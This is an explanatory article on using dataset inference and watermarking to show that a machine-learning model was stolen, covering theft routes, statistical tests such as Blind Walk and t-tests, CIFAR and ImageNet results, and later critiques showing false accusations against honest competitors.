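# Dataset inference and watermarking as evidence that a model was stolen

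## Kinds of model theft and what would prove them

Model theft means taking a machine-learning model, or the material that went into it, without permission from the party that built it (the owner). A thief can copy the finished model, collect its answers to imitate it, or take the data used to train it. Dataset inference and watermarking are two ways for the owner to show afterwards that someone else's model came from theirs. Dataset inference looks for traces of the owner's training data, and watermarking looks for a secret mark that the owner planted in advance. The model being examined, called the suspect model, may turn out to be an independent model, which is one built for the same task without using the owner's model or data. Much of the difficulty is in telling an independent model from a stolen one.

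Dataset inference and watermarking can provide evidence of a theft, but they don't prevent one. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists watermark verification among the defences that supply evidence after a theft. Maini, Yaghini and Papernot pointed out in *Dataset Inference* (2021) that an owner who wanted to block every theft would have to give honest customers worse answers, because thieves can make their queries look like ordinary traffic.

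### What there is to steal

A trained model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* calls them "learnable parameters." During training, a program changes the weights step by step until the function's outputs fit a collection of examples. The US standards agency NIST (2025) separates training from deployment, when the model handles new inputs. Anyone who has the weights and the code to run them has a working copy of the model.

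A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, for example a photograph to "cat" or "lorry". It divides the space of possible inputs into regions, and the decision boundary is the surface where its answer changes from one class to another. The closer an input is to the boundary, the smaller the change that can switch its class.

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far, and picks one. The same probabilities can be used to compute the model's loss on an existing passage, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives each token based on the tokens before it. A low loss means the model predicts the passage well. Training lowers the loss on the training text, which is why many of the tests below measure it.

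Owners of commercial models usually keep the weights on their own servers. Customers send inputs through a query interface and receive answers, sometimes with probabilities.

### Four routes

The most direct way to steal a model is to copy its weights. The thief may be an intruder, an insider, or someone who downloads published weights and breaks the owner's conditions. Maini and colleagues give the example of a model released for academic use only. Thieves often fine-tune the copy (train it further on other data), but this doesn't always hide its origin. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of 21 openly available models and linked Llemma to its ancestor, Meta's Llama 2, even though Llemma's developers had trained it on 750 billion further tokens, more than a third of Llama 2's own training budget. The paper also confirmed that Miqu-70B,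 a model that leaked from the French company Mistral, derives from Llama 2-70B. A copy made this way keeps nearly everything in the original, including the internal arrangement of the weights, whatever the model had memorised, and quite possibly any mark the owner had put there.

Model extraction needs only the query interface. The thief sends in many inputs, records the answers and trains a new model on the pairs. Some thieves collect full probabilities, while others use the owner's model to label their own data. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* that researchers commonly assume the attacker knows neither the target's architecture nor its training data, so the new model's weights need not resemble the original's. But the new model roughly reproduces the original's decision boundary, which was shaped by the owner's training examples,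 so it also carries a weak trace of those examples. Maini and colleagues built dataset inference on this observation. They argued that every stolen copy contains direct or indirect information from the owner's training set, however the thief made the copy.

Distillation applies the same idea to text. A developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies the common version, in which the developer collects the teacher's responses to a set of prompts and fine-tunes an existing base model on them. Distillation is widespread and in itself legitimate, as the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) say in a joint advisory that accuses six Chinese companies of doing it without permission. It counts as theft here only where the teacher's owner forbids it. The student keeps its own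 weights and history, but it now gives higher probability to text like the teacher's. If the owner used a secret rule to bias the teacher's word choices, some of that bias can show up in the student too.

A thief who takes the training data can train a model from scratch, without copying the owner's weights or imitating the outputs of the owner's model. Such a model shows only the ordinary effect of training on those examples, which is a somewhat lower loss or a somewhat greater distance from the decision boundary.

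### Marks, traits and traces of data

A watermark is a secret mark that someone deliberately places in a model or its outputs. In a model, it is usually a trigger set, a group of secret inputs to which the marked model gives unusual answers that the owner chose beforehand. In outputs, it is typically a statistical bias in word choice. A fingerprint is an identifying trait that the owner measures in a finished model without changing it.

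The literature does not keep to this distinction. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, found the same technique, a trigger with a prearranged response, called "instructional fingerprinting" in one work and "backdoor watermarking" in another. Xu and Robey (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, choose the teacher model's words so that a student model trained on them can be traced to the teacher. This is a watermark in the sense used here because the mark is planted.

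Dataset inference is a statistical test of whether a model behaves differently on the owner's training data than on comparable data it was not trained on. It pools many examples, so its results are much more certain than those of membership inference, an older technique that tries to decide whether one particular example was in the training set. Both Liu et al. surveys of the field classify dataset inference as fingerprinting because it adds no signal to the data or the model. It deserves separate treatment because the trace it detects comes from the data rather than from any one model.

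An owner must plant a watermark before the theft, and a mark placed in the model lowers its accuracy somewhat. Dataset inference does not change the model, but it requires a held-out set, which comes from the same source as the training data but which no model has trained on. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, object that this set has to stay secret, since a thief who obtained it could train on it and erase the difference between the model's behavior on the training data and on the held-out set. An owner who publishes the set so that everyone can check the evidence therefore cannot use it again.

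### Three claims

An owner who alleges theft may mean that the suspect model was trained on the owner's data, trained on the outputs of the owner's model, or made from that model's weights. Any of these can be true while the others are false, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for proof of another.

The narrowest claim is "made from my weights." Zhu and colleagues call two models independent if they started from separate random weights, even if both learned from the same data or one was distilled from the other. Comparing weights can therefore give very strong evidence of copying but miss distillation and data theft. Trigger sets can also support this claim, and so can the test of Kuditipudi and colleagues, which looks for traces in the suspect model of the random order of the owner's training examples. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) more simply tests whether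 the suspect's answers resemble those of the owner's model more than those of control models. The reliability of this test depends on the choice of controls, because Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independently trained models with similar training data can behave more alike than a model and its real descendant.

To help prove that a suspect model was trained on their model's outputs, an owner can mark those outputs. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, rewrite the written-out reasoning of the owner's model (the teacher). They report that they can detect the resulting mark in models trained on it (students) with essentially no false alarms. Without a mark, the owner has to show that the suspect predicts the teacher's text suspiciously well. Rawat and colleagues found this very hard to judge from the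 suspect alone and much easier when they compared it with an earlier version of the same model. They also warn that current models are heavily entangled, and that candidate teachers may be students of one another. A positive result may therefore identify the right family of text but the wrong supplier.

Dataset inference supports the claim that a suspect model was trained on the owner's data. Maini and colleagues treat a positive result as covering every route of theft, because each passes on some knowledge of the training set. But the owner cannot tell from the result which route the thief took or how the suspect's maker got the data. If the owner trained on a public collection, a competitor may have lawfully downloaded the same files, and the claim would be true without proving theft. The claim amounts to an accusation of theft only when the data were private.

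### What a positive result is worth

All these tests start from the null hypothesis that the suspect model is independent. The tester then calculates a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true, provided that the test's assumptions hold.

In a scaled-down version of a scheme from *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024), an owner picks a number at random from 1,000 possibilities and inserts it in some documents before publishing them. Later, the owner measures the suspect model's loss on all 1,000 numbers. If the inserted number has the third-lowest loss, the p-value is 0.003, because for a model that never trained on the documents, that number is no different from the other 999 and has a 3 in 1,000 chance of being among the three lowest.

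Suppose the owner had decided beforehand to flag any model that puts the real number in the top ten. The false-positive rate, the share of independent models that the test wrongly flags, is then 1%. The true-positive rate, the share of stolen models that it correctly flags, can't be worked out from the random numbers and has to be measured on models known to be stolen. Say it is 80%. If the owner tests 1,000 independent models and 10 stolen ones, the test flags about 10 of the independent models and 8 of the stolen ones. More than half of the accusations are then false, although each comes with a p-value of 0.01 or less. The probability that a suspect is innocent differs from the p-value because it also depends on how strong the grounds for suspicion were before the test.

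Testing more suspects also raises the chance of a false accusation. Under the same 1% rule, the chance of falsely flagging at least one of 20 independent models is about 18%. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* addresses this with the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires smaller p-values as the number of tests grows.

The weak point is usually the assumptions. In the example, the owner drew the number at random, which makes the p-value exact. The random order of training examples and the random starting weights also make the p-values exact in the tests of Kuditipudi and Zhu and their colleagues. Other tests have to estimate how an independent model would behave. In *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, Chen and Du (2026) trained "shadow" models for this purpose, some distilled and some not. Their test flagged every distilled suspect at a 2% significance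 level, in a small study with one teacher. Zhang and colleagues argue that outsiders cannot make such an estimate for a training-data claim about a large commercial model, because they don't know the rest of the training set and can't afford to retrain the model without the disputed part. If Zhang and colleagues are right, the user of a test without built-in randomness cannot know its false-positive rate.

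A false positive is a wrongful accusation, and the innocent developer may face a lawsuit or a demand to hand over its weights. Raising the score above which a suspect model counts as stolen makes false positives less likely but lets more thefts go undetected. In their work on false claims, Liu and colleagues describe how a judge might set this threshold. If it is the highest score among several independent models, few stolen models will fall below it, but an unlucky honest developer's model may exceed it. Using the lowest score among known extracted copies protects the honest developer, but a thief then needs to weaken the trace only a little to avoid detection. Liu and colleagues consider an average over both groups the most sensible choice in practice.

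A result below the threshold does not prove that a suspect model is innocent. Maini and colleagues therefore define dataset inference with two possible outcomes, theft and "inconclusive". A test can miss a stolen model because the owner used too few examples, because the test doesn't suit how the model was stolen, or because the thief interfered. For example, one of the weight tests of Zhu and colleagues gives exact p-values, but a thief can defeat it by shuffling the order of the model's internal units, without changing any of its answers.

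### What the tester can see

Which tests are possible depends on access to the suspect model. With black-box access, the tester sees only the model's answers. Grey-box access adds its probabilities or loss, and white-box access adds its weights. Usage varies, and Rawat and colleagues call their method black-box although it needs the suspect's probabilities, which makes it grey-box by this definition. An owner querying a competitor's public interface often gets only answers. The tester has white-box access if the weights are openly published or if both sides submit their models to a neutral arbitrator such as a court. Maini and colleagues had arbitration in mind for the white-box form of their test. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) offers a test for a distilled student model with published weights, which needs neither the teacher's weights nor its training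 data.

In the table, a tester with more access can also use the tests further to the left.

| Route of theft | Black-box: answers only | Grey-box: probabilities or loss too | White-box: weights too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied weights | Trigger set; similarity of answers against control models | Training-order test | Comparison of weights |
| Model extraction | Dataset inference from labels; trigger set, if the mark survives | No separate test | Dataset inference using distances to the decision boundary |
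| Distillation of a language model | Watermark in the teacher's answers | Comparison with an earlier version of the suspect, or with shadow models | Detection from the student's weights |
| Taken training data | Dataset inference from labels (classifiers) | Dataset inference from loss; random numbers planted in the data | Dataset inference using distances to the decision boundary (classifiers) |

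## Running dataset inference on a classifier

Dataset inference started with image classifiers. Maini and colleagues' 2021 method relies on a side effect of training. When a classifier trains on a photograph labelled "cat", the update moves the decision boundary slightly away from that photograph, leaving it deeper inside the "cat" region. Cat photographs outside the training set usually still fall in the right region, but on average they are closer to the boundary. A copy trained on the model's answers inherits some of this extra distance between the owner's training examples and the boundary.

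The owner therefore measures the distance to the suspect model's boundary from some of the owner's training examples and from similar examples that neither model trained on. Maini and colleagues call the first group private points and the second public points. The public points serve as the held-out set, and in the experiments they came from each benchmark's test set. If the private points lie clearly farther from the boundary, the owner concludes that the suspect derives from the owner's model or data. Before starting, the owner sets the highest acceptable false-positive rate and the largest number of private points to reveal.

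### Measuring the distance to the boundary

To a classifier, an image is a list of pixel values, so the distance between two images depends only on how much their pixels differ. With white-box access, the owner can search for the shortest way out of a region. Starting from an image x, the owner picks another class t and looks for the smallest change δ that makes the model answer t:

minimise Δ(x, x + δ) subject to f(x + δ) = t

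Here f is the suspect model and Δ is a measure of distance. The owner searches by gradient descent, using the weights to work out which small pixel changes would move the answer towards t fastest, making those changes, and repeating. Maini and colleagues allow up to 500 steps and stop as soon as the class changes. They search towards ten classes with each of three measures of distance: the sum of all the pixel changes (ℓ1), the straight-line distance (ℓ2) and the largest change to any single pixel (ℓ∞). This gives 30 numbers per image. For a model with 100 classes, they search only towards the ten with the highest predicted probabilities for each image.

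With black-box access the owner can't compute gradients, so Maini and colleagues invented a cruder procedure called Blind Walk. The owner draws some random noise and keeps adding it to the image, checking the suspect model's label after each step, until the label is no longer correct or 50 steps have passed. The distance covered is one measurement. The owner makes ten walks with each of three kinds of noise (uniform, Gaussian and Laplace), measuring the distance with ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 respectively. This also gives 30 numbers per image. Blind Walk needs only labels, not probabilities, so it works on nearly any public classifier.

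In most of the experiments, Blind Walk gave stronger evidence than the gradient search, even though the gradient search has more information and finds the nearest boundary more accurately. Maini and colleagues suggest that the nearest boundary is the wrong thing to measure. Classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, images with tiny, carefully chosen changes that produce a wrong answer, and these exist even right beside training images. A gradient search tends to find one of them, whereas random walks mostly miss them and so give a better estimate of how far the image is from a boundary in a typical direction. The researchers also mention that gradient searches can be numerically unstable. They did not test either explanation separately, but an owner with full access still has a practical reason to run both procedures.

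### From 30 numbers to a verdict

The owner now has to turn each image's 30 distances into a single score. To learn how, the owner measures the distances for private and public images on the original model, whose training images are known, and trains a small regressor (a model that outputs a number instead of a class) on them. Maini and colleagues use a two-layer network trained to give private images low scores and public images high ones. A low score then means that an image's distances resemble those of a training image. The owner can finish the regressor before querying the suspect model, so the owner doesn't need to tailor the scoring rule to the suspect's answers.

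Next, the owner draws equal numbers of private and public images, measures their 30 distances on the suspect model and feeds them to the regressor. If the suspect is independent, the private images are nothing special to it and the two groups should have similar average scores. The owner checks this with a one-sided t-test, which divides the difference between the averages by the amount of random variation to expect in that difference:

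t = (average public score − average private score) / √(s²_public/n + s²_private/n)

In the formula, n is the number of images in each group and s² is the variance of the scores within a group. The test is one-sided because only lower scores on the private images count as evidence of theft. A large t gives a small p-value. If the p-value is below the limit set at the start, the owner declares the model stolen. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

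Suppose the owner reveals 10 private images, the average scores differ by 1.0, and the scores in each group have a standard deviation of 0.8. The expected random variation in the difference is 0.8 × √(2/10), or about 0.36, so t is 2.8 and the p-value is about 0.006. If the theft left a weaker trace and the averages differed by only 0.5, t would be 1.4 and the p-value about 0.09, which is inconclusive. With 40 images in each group, the random variation halves, so t returns to 2.8 and the p-value falls to about 0.003. An owner can therefore compensate for a difference half as large by revealing four times as many images.

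### Why many points succeed where one fails

Maini and colleagues also analysed a model simple enough to work out by hand. There are two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has K informative coordinates, which equal y times a fixed vector u, and D noise coordinates, written x₂, which are drawn independently of each other and of the class from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². A linear classifier multiplies every coordinate by a weight, adds up the results and outputs the sign of the total.

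Training starts with all weights at zero and goes through the m training examples once, adding each example, multiplied by its label y, to the weights. At the end, the weights on the informative coordinates are m·u. The weights on the noise coordinates, w₂, are the sum of every training example's noise multiplied by its label. These noise weights are useless for classification, but they contain a faint trace of every training example.

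In this model, the prediction margin (the stand-in for distance from the boundary) is y times the classifier's total:

margin = m‖u‖² + y(w₂ · x₂)

The first term is the same for every input. For a new input, the second term averages zero, because the new noise is unrelated to w₂. For a training example, w₂ contains that example's own noise, and multiplying the noise by itself gives its squared length, which averages Dσ². Training examples therefore have a margin larger by Dσ² on average.

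Membership inference is difficult because w₂ also contains the noise of the other training examples, which makes individual margins vary with a standard deviation of about σ²√(mD). In the paper's example, with m = 50,000 training examples, K = 100 and D = 900, the gap between the two average margins is 900σ², while the standard deviation is about 6,700σ², more than seven times as large. Guessing that an input was in the training set if its margin is above the midpoint between the two averages is right 52.6% of the time. (The formula printed in the paper's theorem gives 53.8%, but that is the probability that a random training example has a larger margin than a random new input, which is a slightly easier question.) As the training set grows, the accuracy approaches 50%.

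Dataset inference compares averages. Suppose the owner averages the margins of all 50,000 training examples and, separately, those of 50,000 new inputs. The gap stays at 900σ², but most of the random variation cancels out, and the standard deviation of the difference drops to σ²√(2D), or about 42σ². A cut-off halfway between "stolen" and "independent" is more than ten standard deviations from either, so the probability of a wrong verdict is about 10⁻²⁶. This probability doesn't depend on the size of the training set, because each example in a larger set affects the model less, but the owner has proportionally more examples to average.

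This calculation uses the whole training set, but in practice the owner wants to reveal only a few dozen examples. With only 10 private and 10 public inputs, the same linear model would give the right verdict just 56% of the time. So the theory explains why pooling helps, but not the paper's success with ten images. That success requires real networks to leave far more room around each training image than the linear classifier does. Maini and colleagues expected something like this, since networks with many more weights are known to memorise more of their training data.

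### Results on small image classifiers

The main experiments used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of 60,000 colour pictures each, measuring 32 by 32 pixels, with 10 and 100 classes respectively. The owner's model was a Wide ResNet, an image network common at the time. The results date from 2021 and come from small models and small pictures, so the p-values can't be carried over to today's much larger models.

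Maini and colleagues staged six kinds of theft. In two, the thief had the owner's training data and either used it to distill the owner's model or trained a network of a different design on it from scratch. In two others, the thief had the owner's model and either fine-tuned it on pictures it had labelled itself or used "zero-shot" distillation, which trains a copy entirely on synthetic inputs to avoid any contact with the training data. The paper introduced this last attack specifically to evade the test. In the remaining two, the thief could only query the model and performed model extraction with up to 500,000 pictures from another collection, recording either the top label or the full set of class scores. The unaltered original and one independent model served as controls.

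The table gives p-values with 10 private images revealed. Those for the thefts and the original are rounded to a power of ten.

| Suspect model | CIFAR-10, gradient search | CIFAR-10, Blind Walk | CIFAR-100, gradient search | CIFAR-100, Blind Walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's model, unaltered | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴² | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Distilled with the owner's data | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ |
| New design trained on the owner's data | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹⁴ |
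| Fine-tuned copy | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻²⁷ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Zero-shot distillation | 10⁻² | 10⁻² | 10⁻² | 10⁻² |
| Extraction from labels | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² | 10⁻¹ |
| Extraction from class scores | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² | 10⁻¹ |
| Independent model | 1 | 0.675 | 0.545 | 1 |

The evidence is strongest when the stolen copy retains the most from the owner's model. A fine-tuned copy starts from the owner's weights, and five epochs of training on new images did little to move the decision boundary away from the old training images. In zero-shot distillation and extraction, the owner's data influences the copy only through the model's answers, and the traces are much fainter. For extraction on CIFAR-100, Blind Walk gave p-values of about 0.1, which is inconclusive by the usual standards. Many owners would face these conditions, with a thief who had only query access and a suspect model that returns only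 labels. Maini and colleagues point out that zero-shot distillation and extraction take the most queries and so cost the thief the most.

More private images help with the weak cases. For most thefts, the owner needed at most about 40 private images to reach a p-value of 0.01, and often only 20. For extraction from class scores on CIFAR-100, switching from Blind Walk to the gradient search cut the number from 40 to 20. The paper's abstract gives a round figure of 50 images, and its conference slides give "fewer than 60".

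These figures are slightly more favorable than what an owner would see in a real dispute. Maini and colleagues ran each test 100 times on freshly drawn images and combined the 100 p-values using their harmonic mean, an average in which the smallest values count most. An owner who reveals ten images once gets only one p-value, which may be less convincing than the combined figure.

Further experiments used SVHN, a collection of house-number digits cropped from street photographs. With 10 private images, every stolen model had a p-value of about 0.01 or lower. One thief queried the owner's model with only random noise and trained a copy that classified 90.2% of the test digits correctly. Dataset inference detected that copy too, with a p-value of about 0.01. The independent model's p-value was around 0.1, no higher than for the extracted CIFAR-100 copies, so a p-value of that size is not grounds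 for suspicion.

Maini and colleagues also used SVHN to test partial data theft. They trained a competitor's model on its own images plus a varying fraction of the owner's training set. The p-value was 0.31 with no overlap, 0.008 when the competitor used 30% of the owner's set, and 0.003 when it used all of it. A thief who takes only part of the data, or mixes it with a lot of other material, can still be caught, at least if the owner happens to test with images from the stolen part or with enough images from the whole set.

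The largest experiment used ImageNet, which has more than a million full-sized photographs in 1,000 classes. The owner's model was again a Wide ResNet, and the suspects were AlexNet and Inception V3, two older public networks that other researchers had trained on the same photographs. Ten private images were enough for p-values of about 0.001. This shows that the trace doesn't disappear when the training set is large and the suspect has a different design. But the experiment covers only the case where the thief takes the data, because nobody had yet found a practical way to extract an ImageNet model. The results also include no independent ImageNet model, so they can't show that the test would have cleared one.

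The same gap limits the other experiments. One independent model per collection is enough to show that the test doesn't flag every model, but far too few to measure a false-positive rate. Later work did find false positives. *Holmes* (2025), for example, found them on independently fine-tuned image models. *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (2022) also described how a thief can evade the test.

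### Queries and disclosure

Blind Walk queries the model for a label at every step. According to Maini and colleagues, testing 100 images takes fewer than 30,000 queries, or about 300 per image and 10 per walk. For most kinds of theft, 10 of the 30 distances were enough to reach a p-value of 0.01, which would cut the number of queries to about a third. They also found that once an owner has 10 distances per image, testing another image adds more evidence than measuring more distances for the same one.

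Another drawback is that each query about a private image sends a slightly noisy version of that image to the party suspected of theft, which is why the paper counts its results in private images revealed. Fresh images give the most evidence per query but also reveal the most data, so the owner has to weigh the two case by case. An owner of medical scans, for example, may prefer to have a neutral arbitrator run the test, as Maini and colleagues had already proposed for the white-box version.

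The owner can run dataset inference even on a model that went on sale years ago, if the training data and a held-out set still exist.

### Encoders trained without labels

Many image models are encoders rather than classifiers. An encoder turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a representation, which customers use to build their own classifiers or search tools. Developers usually train encoders on unlabelled pictures, which is called self-supervised learning. In one common form, contrastive learning, the encoder learns to give similar representations to altered versions of the same picture, such as crops or colour changes, and different representations to different pictures. Because an encoder has no classes, it has no decision boundary, and Blind Walk has nothing to measure.

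The obvious substitute is to compare the encoder's training loss on private and public images. *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* (2022) tried this and found a much weaker signal than in classifiers. The paper attributes this to training on many altered versions of each picture, which makes the encoder memorise the original less.

Dziedzic, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models*, got a stronger signal by looking at the representations as a group. They reasoned that an encoder's representations of its training images are distributed slightly differently from its representations of new images. To detect this difference, the tester splits the owner's training images at random into two parts and runs the first part through the suspect encoder. The tester then fits a Gaussian mixture model to the representations,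 which describes where they lie using overlapping bell-shaped clusters (10 for the small collections and 50 for ImageNet). The mixture model assigns a likelihood to any further representation, which is high if the representation falls where those from the first part were dense.

The tester next runs the second part of the training images and a held-out set through the encoder and compares their average log-likelihoods under the mixture model. An independent encoder was trained on none of these images, so the two averages should be about equal. If the encoder was trained on the owner's images, or copied from one that was, the second part should resemble the first more closely than the held-out set does. The tester runs a one-sided t-test and counts a p-value below 0.05 as theft. The tester fits the mixture model to the suspect's representations, whereas the regressor for classifiers comes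 from the owner's model.

The test depends on the held-out set having the same distribution as the training set. Dziedzic and colleagues noticed that the official training and test sets of SVHN have different distributions, so they pooled the two and split them again at random before training the owner's encoder. In their protocol, a trusted arbitrator does the same. An owner who has already trained an encoder can't do this, so they need to have set aside a random held-out set before training. The protocol also uses the entire held-out set and an equal number of training images. This comes to thousands of images, compared with a few dozen for the classifier version, which is a good reason to have the arbitrator run the test.

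Dziedzic and colleagues trained encoders on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, added a published ImageNet encoder, and extracted copies of all three using four sets of query images. The copies made with the most queries all had p-values below 0.05, ranging from 0.04 for a CIFAR-10 encoder copied using SVHN images to 6 × 10⁻⁴¹ for an SVHN encoder copied using SVHN images. The independent encoders had p-values between 0.08 and 0.62. A thief can disguise an encoder by shuffling the numbers in each representation, padding them with zeros or rescaling them, none of which matters much to customers. Copies disguised in these ways still had p-values below 0.01.

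Better copies were generally easier to detect. When the thief queried the ImageNet encoder with SVHN images, the p-value was 0.12 after 5,000 queries, 0.011 after 50,000 and 0.0003 after 250,000. But more queries did not always lower the p-value. With CIFAR-10 images as queries, a copy made with 10,000 queries had a p-value of about 10⁻²⁰, while copies made with 30,000 and 40,000 queries had p-values of 0.09 and 0.07 and would not have been detected. Differences this large suggest that the result depends a good deal on the particular training run. Further training of a copy also weakens the evidence. When Dziedzic and colleagues continued to train a stolen SVHN encoder on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, the p-value was still 9 × 10⁻⁶ after 10 passes over the data but 0.68 after 25.

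Later retests were much less favourable. Xie, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Ownership Verification in Contrastive Pre-trained Models*, ran the method against encoders trained directly on the disputed images, which should be the easy case. It detected 20% of these encoders on CIFAR-10 and 30% on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with no false alarms. On ten publicly available ImageNet encoders, the p-values ranged from 0.15 to 0.99, when all should have been below 0.05. One of the ten, a ResNet50 trained with the SimSiam method, had a p-value of 0.56, although Dziedzic and colleagues had reported 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ for their ImageNet encoder, which had the same design and training data.

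Xie and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they had little reason to make the older one perform well. But Dziedzic and colleagues had tuned their settings on the owner's encoder, which may have made the test look more reliable than it is on someone else's model. It is safest to treat a positive result from the encoder test as some evidence of theft, and a negative result as very little evidence against it.

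The rival method relies on the fact that contrastive learning trains an encoder to give similar representations to different crops of the same picture. It checks whether the suspect's representations of these crops are more similar when the picture belongs to the owner's training set. For comparison, the owner trains a "shadow" encoder without the disputed data. The method identified all ten ImageNet encoders with p-values of 0.001 or lower, using 0.1% of the training images. One run took about five minutes, compared with nearly three hours for the older test.

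That test does not work on masked models, which learn by filling in hidden parts of a picture. In *Dataset Ownership Verification for Pre-trained Masked Models*, Xie, Song and colleagues (2025) propose another, which measures how well a small added network can reconstruct the representations of the hidden parts. It identified all 14 ImageNet models they tried, with p-values of 0.03 or lower, while the 2022 method identified none of the masked models on which they compared the two. The innocent cases were easy, because they tested ImageNet models against claims over quite different collections, such as photographs of food. Since the right test depends on the training method, an owner who wants to test an encoder has to find out, or guess, how its maker trained it.

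## False accusations and missed thefts in dataset inference

Maini and colleagues designed dataset inference to keep false accusations below a rate that the owner sets in advance. In *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (2022, revised 2023), Sebastian Szyller, Rui Zhang, Jian Liu and N. Asokan disputed that it does. They found that the black-box test can accuse an honest competitor whose data come from the same distribution as the owner's, meaning that both datasets look like random samples from one large pool. They also found that a thief can train a model on stolen data so that the test misses the theft.

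### An honest competitor with similar data

Szyller and colleagues first criticized the choice of independent model in the original CIFAR-10 experiment. They say it was trained on the same 10,000 public images that the owner used to train the regressor, which probably made the test look better than it is.

This control is also hard to trust because a model trained on the public images should place them unusually far from its decision boundary. That is the opposite of the pattern that counts as theft, so this model was very easy to clear. A real competitor would have trained on neither group. Maini and colleagues had noted in a footnote that they included the control only for contrast and that the test did not depend on it.

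Szyller and colleagues kept the original code and changed only the data. They randomly split the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images into halves of 25,000, then trained the owner's model on one half and an honest competitor's model on the other. They again used the official test set as the public images. They did the same with CIFAR-100. The table gives averages over five runs, with 10 private images revealed. The score gap is the average public score minus the average private score, so a large positive gap counts as evidence of theft.

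| Model | CIFAR-10: accuracy | Score gap | p-value | CIFAR-100: accuracy | Score gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's model | 87% | 1.62 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 65% | 1.80 | 10⁻³⁰ |
| Honest competitor, trained on the other half | 87% | 1.14 | 10⁻⁸ | 66% | 0.32 | 10⁻² |
| Control trained on the public images | 64% | −0.29 | 0.46 | 51% | −0.37 | 0.67 |

On CIFAR-10, the evidence against the honest competitor is stronger than the evidence Blind Walk gave of four of the six real thefts in the 2021 paper. The CIFAR-100 evidence is weaker, but an owner using a 5% significance level would still accuse the competitor. When Szyller and colleagues revealed up to 100 private images, the competitor's p-value fell further. A chance difference between two small samples would have shrunk as the samples grew, so the test was detecting a systematic difference.

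Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021) had already found the same thing in *Defending against Model Stealing via Verifying Embedded External Features*. They also split the CIFAR-10 training set in half, then trained a VGG on one half and a ResNet on the other. The models were independent, but the test flagged each as stolen from the other, with a p-value of 10⁻⁷ for the ResNet and 10⁻⁵ for the VGG. A second VGG, trained on images with random noise added, still got a p-value of 10⁻⁴. Li and colleagues concluded that models learn similar features from similar data, whoever owns the data. *MOVE* (2022), an extended version of their paper, repeats the finding.

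### What the linear formula shows

Szyller and colleagues also returned to the linear classifier from the 2021 paper, which is trained on m examples with D noise coordinates of variance σ². Maini and colleagues had calculated the chance of a wrong verdict when the owner averages over the whole training set. Szyller and colleagues instead let the owner reveal only k private examples and compare them with k public ones.

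For an honest competitor's model, the two averages have the same expected value, but their difference varies with a standard deviation of σ²√(2mD/k). The owner flags the model if the difference exceeds Dσ²/2, which is halfway between the values expected for an independent model and a stolen one. Dividing this threshold by the standard deviation gives

false-positive rate = 1 − Φ(√(kD) / (2√(2m)))

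where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

With D = 10 and m = 50,000, the denominator is about 632. If the owner reveals k = 50 examples, the numerator is √500, or about 22, the ratio is 0.035, and the false-positive rate is 49%. Revealing 10,000 examples raises the ratio to 0.5 and lowers the rate to 31%. An owner who revealed all 50,000 would still wrongly flag 13% of independent models.

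The value of D strongly affects these figures. Maini and colleagues used D = 900 in their example, for which the formula gives a rate of 37% at k = 50 and 1% at about k = 2,400. Szyller and colleagues reply that this many noise coordinates would ruin the classifier. They show this by also assuming that the informative vector u has length at most 1/√m and that σ² is greater than 1/(10√m). The classifier's accuracy on new inputs is then at most Φ(10/√D), which is 99.9% for D = 10 but only 63% for D = 900.

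The added assumptions make the useful signal weaker when the training set is larger, which needn't be true of real data. With a stronger signal, the classifier could still be accurate with 900 noise coordinates. The 99.9% figure also requires the lowest noise level allowed. With σ² = 0.0625, which the paper describes as close to CIFAR-10, and 500 training examples, the same calculation gives an accuracy of at most 59% even for D = 10. So the linear model can't show which value of D is realistic. The false-positive formula holds without either assumption, given the halfway threshold.

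That threshold matters too, because it balances false accusations against missed thefts, whereas the real procedure fixes the false-positive rate and uses the t-test to set the threshold. If the owner in the linear model required a 1% false-positive rate with k = 50 and D = 10, the test would meet it but would catch only about 1.2% of stolen models, because a few dozen examples carry very little information in the linear setting. More examples also make errors caused by small samples rarer, while in the CIFAR experiments they made the accusation stronger. The formula shows why small samples are unreliable, but it can't explain a p-value of 10⁻⁸.

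### What the theorem for neural networks shows

A second theorem covers multilayer networks with ReLU units (which replace negative values with zero). It assumes the owner and the competitor use the same architecture and draw their data from the same distribution. With probability at least one half, the expected margins of the two networks then differ by no more than a small number ε. Szyller and colleagues conclude that dataset inference will produce false positives at least half the time, however many examples the owner reveals.

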